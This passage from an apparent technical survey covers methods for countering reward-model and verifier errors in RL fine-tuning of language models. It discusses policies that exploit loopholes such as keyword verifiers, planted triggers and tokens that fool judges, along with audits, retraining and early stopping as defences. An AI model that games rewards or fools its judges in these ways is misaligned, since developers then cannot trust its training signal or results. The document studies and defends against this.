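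| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but the smaller gains may be chance. In a GRPO experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues also tried r̂ without the adjusted standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They interpret the drop as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary, but by their algebra, removing the adjustment should change nothing, so the difference looks like run-to-run variation. With injected random errors, the correction recovered 6.7 of the 27.4 points that Qwen3-4B had lost on MATH. The correction restores the average gradient but also amplifies the noise by a factor of 1/J, so a short run can still fall well behind.

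All of this assumes random errors. Zhu and Kang tested a related method, forward correction, on math problems where half of the reference answers were wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. J is zero or negative on a question with a wrong reference answer, and dividing by a positive average J does not correct the sign.

Zhu and Kang found the same with natural errors. They corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Correcting the labels worked because it changed the reward error itself. Models trained on the original examples ended 6 to 12 points below models trained on the corrected ones, and with forward correction the gap was 5 to 16 points.

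The correction also fails when the policy can trigger the error. For the earlier keyword verifier, with FPR = 37.5% and J = 0.625, the corrected reward is 1 for an accepted answer and −0.6 for a rejected one. The right answer and the keyword answer still get the same reward, so the policy still moves to whichever is more likely. Re-estimating the rates during training doesn't help, because J goes to zero as the policy shifts to the keyword answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either kind of correction against a false positive that the policy can trigger.

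Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only the verifier's verdicts and the policy can be guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making right answers rarer. Swapping the labels "right" and "accepted error" would leave the training record unchanged, so an update that helps under one labeling hurts under the other. The result also covers KL penalties.

### Audits of the policy's own answers

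An audit is a check that reveals an answer's true reward. Suppose developers audit a random share s of the policy's answers and train on

r_P + (a/s)(r_G − r_P),

where a is 1 if they audited the answer and 0 otherwise. The average of this reward is r_G, whatever errors the verifier makes. With s = 5%, an unaudited keyword answer earns 1 and an audited one earns 1 − 20 = −19, so the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

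The audits turn bias into noise, which smaller steps and larger batches can reduce. They also add Δ²(1 − s)/s to the reward variance, or 19Δ² when s = 5%. A trigger that occurs in one answer in a million will rarely come up in an audit, but it also contributes little to the gradient until it becomes common.

Moya and colleagues use audits differently. They estimate the gradient of the probability of the accepted errors that the audits have found. They then remove the part of it that lies along the reward gradient and step against the rest with weight λ. Since this leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged, any probability that accepted errors lose goes to right answers, provided that the verifier never rejects a right answer. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong,

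q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/(4λκ))(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where D bounds the verifier's pressure towards accepted errors and κ measures how effectively the correction can act. The second term is an error floor that falls as λ grows. The theorem requires the audits to cover every accepted error that the policy produces.

In the experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two, and the prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. After plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were right. With the correction, 97.2% were right when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were. This is a strong result for partial auditing, although the task had a single loophole that the audits were bound to find.

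Developers can also switch to a trusted verifier on some training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments with planted triggers, when they did this every tenth step, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required the trusted verifier every second step. When the two verifiers alternate, a wrong answer that contains the trigger earns an average reward of 0.5. This is the same average as in the earlier runs where the trigger worked half the time, which also went well.

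### Making first-order errors cancel

Statisticians often need to estimate one quantity while another, which they call a nuisance, is known only approximately. Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, study SGD in this situation. One of their examples is the model

Y = θX + g(W) + noise.

Let Y be an annotator's rating of an answer, X its length and W its topic. Developers want θ, the effect of length, but have only an estimate ĝ of the effect of topic. The usual gradient for squared error is −(Y − ĝ − θX)X, so any error in ĝ shifts the estimate of θ. An orthogonalized gradient replaces the last X with X − ĥ(W), where ĥ predicts length from topic. This difference is the part of length that topic doesn't explain, and it is nearly uncorrelated with the error in ĝ.

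Suppose there is one topic, and length has a mean and variance of 1. If ĝ is too low by 0.1, the usual gradient makes θ too high by 0.05. If ĥ is also too low by 0.1, the orthogonalized gradient makes θ too high by 0.009. Halving both mistakes halves the first error and cuts the second to about a quarter, because the second depends on the product of the two mistakes.

Yu and colleagues prove this in general for SGD with a fixed step size. Let e be the error of the nuisance estimate and e′ the error of the estimated correction. The floor on the squared distance from the optimum is of order e² for ordinary SGD and e⁴ + e²e′² after orthogonalization. Both methods also have a noise term that shrinks with the step size. The theorem assumes strong convexity, a nuisance estimate close to the truth, and separate data for learning it.

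A policy gradient isn't orthogonal to its reward model, because changing the reward by Δ changes the gradient by ∇E[Δ], a first-order effect that is usually not zero at the optimum. The audited reward has the product form that orthogonality requires, so if developers misjudge the audit rate s by 10%, about a tenth of the reward error remains. But the audited reward's correction term contains r_G, which can't be obtained from a reward model alone.

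*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward models that can't represent human preferences, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method first trains a more flexible auxiliary model to predict annotators' choices. When fitting the reward model, it subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the labeled pairs and adds the average predicted loss over new pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is known, these two terms cancel on average, so errors in the auxiliary model cause no bias.

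Ye and colleagues' method doesn't move the limit when the reward model is misspecified. They split the regret into a part from misspecification, a part from the variance of the fitted parameters and a small remainder. The method reduces only the variance part and leaves the misspecification part unchanged. Their "double robustness" guarantee, which allows either the reference policy or the auxiliary model to be wrong, holds only if the reward model is correctly specified. Lower variance can still help when data is limited. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, 77% to 81% of the method's responses won against the baselines.

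### Extrapolating from two bias levels

If developers can change the size of a bias by a known factor, they can cancel most of it without knowing how large it is. For example, if we ignore the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's group mean shrinks the expected gradient to 7/8 of its correct size in groups of eight and to 15/16 in groups of sixteen. Doubling the gradient from groups of sixteen and subtracting the gradient from groups of eight gives 30/16 − 14/16 = 1, the correct size.

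This is Richardson extrapolation. Suppose an estimate depends on a small number p as T(p) = T₀ + pT₁ + p²T₂ + …, and we want T₀. For any C > 1,

(C·T(p) − T(Cp))/(C − 1) = T₀ − Cp²T₂ + …,

so the first-order error disappears. Genans and Scornet (2026), in *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias*, apply it to training data with missing entries. Filling the gaps with guesses biases the gradient roughly in proportion to the share p of missing entries. Their method, Richardson-SGD, hides additional entries at random so that the share becomes Cp, computes a second gradient and combines the two. With p = 10% and C = 2, it hides one in nine of the observed entries.

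For strongly convex losses and a single pass through the data, this combination lowers the floor on the squared distance from the optimum from order p² to order p⁴. It also amplifies noise: with C = 2 and equal variances, Genans and Scornet's bound allows up to ten times the variance of a single gradient. The result assumes that entries go missing independently and requires a good estimate of p, since an error in p adds directly to the remaining bias.

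A frozen reward model has no setting that doubles its unknown error. Developers could add a length bonus, but comparing the gradients with and without it would show only the effect of the bonus. They could also lower J by flipping a verifier's verdicts at random, but to extrapolate back to J = 1 they would need to know the original J, in which case they could use the formula for r̂ directly.

### Retraining the reward model

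New labels for the policy's current answers can reduce the gradient bias if the labels are right on average and the reward model can fit them. If the annotators favor long answers, the new labels have the same flaw and the bias remains.

Retraining a reward model on perfect labels may only move its bias from one answer to another. Suppose a policy can give a good answer or one of two bad ones, B and C, and the reward model overrates each bad answer until it is trained on labels for that answer. The policy first settles on B. Developers label B and retrain the reward model, which corrects B's score, and the policy moves to C. They then label C. If they keep the labels for B, the third reward model scores both bad answers correctly and the policy moves to the good answer. If they train only on the latest labels, the reward model overrates B again and the policy alternates between B and C.

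Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the annotators, the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model labeled the pairs, and a newly trained proxy guided 6,000 steps of PPO.

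The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed over the first three rounds, with little further gain after that. The true reward fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth. Keeping all the old labels worked best, partly because it meant more data. But training only on the latest labels also beat the first round with the same amount of data, so labeling the current policy's answers helps even without adding data.

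Every design still showed some over-optimization after four rounds. In each round, the distribution of proxy rewards first moved closer to that of the true rewards, then diverged at high KL, where the policy had moved away from the answers in the training data. Since the large model's labels were correct by definition, the experiment shows what retraining can achieve without annotator bias.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had improved. They attribute this to lost entropy, because training has little to select from when a policy hardly varies its answers. Vanishing gradients in near-certain softmax policies have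 the same effect.

Hardening a judge is a narrower form of retraining. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, developers fine-tuned a judge on the tokens that had fooled it. Average false positives per GRPO run fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses seen before did not recur. A new search then found other tokens that made the hardened judges accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

### Combining several reward models

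Averaging several reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. If K models have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair has correlation c, the error of the average has variance

σ²(c + (1 − c)/K).

Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. In this formula, that corresponds to c ≈ 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones. Wolf and colleagues averaged the proxies from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using only the latest one.

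Pessimism lowers the reward wherever it might be wrong. Suppose we know a bound u(y) on the size of the reward error for each answer, and train on r_P − u. This adjusted reward is never above r_G and never more than 2u below it. For the policy that maximizes it, therefore,

regret ≤ 2E_π*[u].

Only the uncertainty about the intended policy's answers matters, so a huge error on a rare bad answer does no harm if u is large enough for that answer. In the one-in-a-million example, where the reward model overvalues a worthless answer by 10, u = 10 brings that answer's score down to 0.

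In practice nobody has such a bound, so developers use disagreement between models instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) discounts rewards where several value estimates disagree or annotators' ratings vary. The method assumes that an increasing function of this disagreement and variation bounds the average reward error. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with synthetic annotators, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%.

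The assumption fails for shared errors. If every model learned from annotators who favor long answers, they all add the same bonus for length, so their scores don't differ because of it. The minimum of their scores still includes the bonus. Wolf and colleagues also trained on the minimum score over the proxies from all rounds. With the larger proxies, this worked almost as well as keeping all the labels, but those proxies were trained on answers from different policies, which probably made their errors less alike.

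### Stopping early

Early stopping does not change the limit, but relies on a guarantee that holds for a finite time. In the keyword example, accuracy rises from 20% to 28% before it falls towards zero, so a run that stops at the peak keeps the gain. The earlier theorem on errors in improbable answers gives such a guarantee for a time that grows with the logarithm of their rarity. But stopping early also prevents rare right answers from becoming likely. In a tabular policy, a right answer and an overrated wrong one with the same proxy reward and initial probability gain probability at the same rate, so no stopping time makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

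When should a trainer stop? Moya and colleagues give the exact condition for a verifier without false negatives. If p is the share of answers that it accepts and q the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q), and it falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

At p = 80% and q = 20%, accuracy falls if q rises faster than p. The training log contains p but not q.

The log can't show which accepted answers are wrong. A stopping rule based only on the log therefore stops at the same times whether or not there are any, even though a run with wrong answers may be getting worse and a run without them should continue. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were initially wrong, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

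The worse run can even earn the higher reward. Zhu and Kang's model earned a 149% higher average reward when its own wrong answers were used as the reference answers than when correct ones were, because it could easily reproduce its own answers.

A useful signal has to come from outside the training reward, such as audits of the policy's answers at regular checkpoints. Near 50% accuracy, a drop of 5 points equals two standard errors with about 800 independent audits per checkpoint. Testing the same prompts every time usually reduces the number of audits needed. A second reward model is cheaper than audits, and a fall in its score while the first model's score rises is a reason to stop and audit. But if the two models share an error, both scores keep rising.
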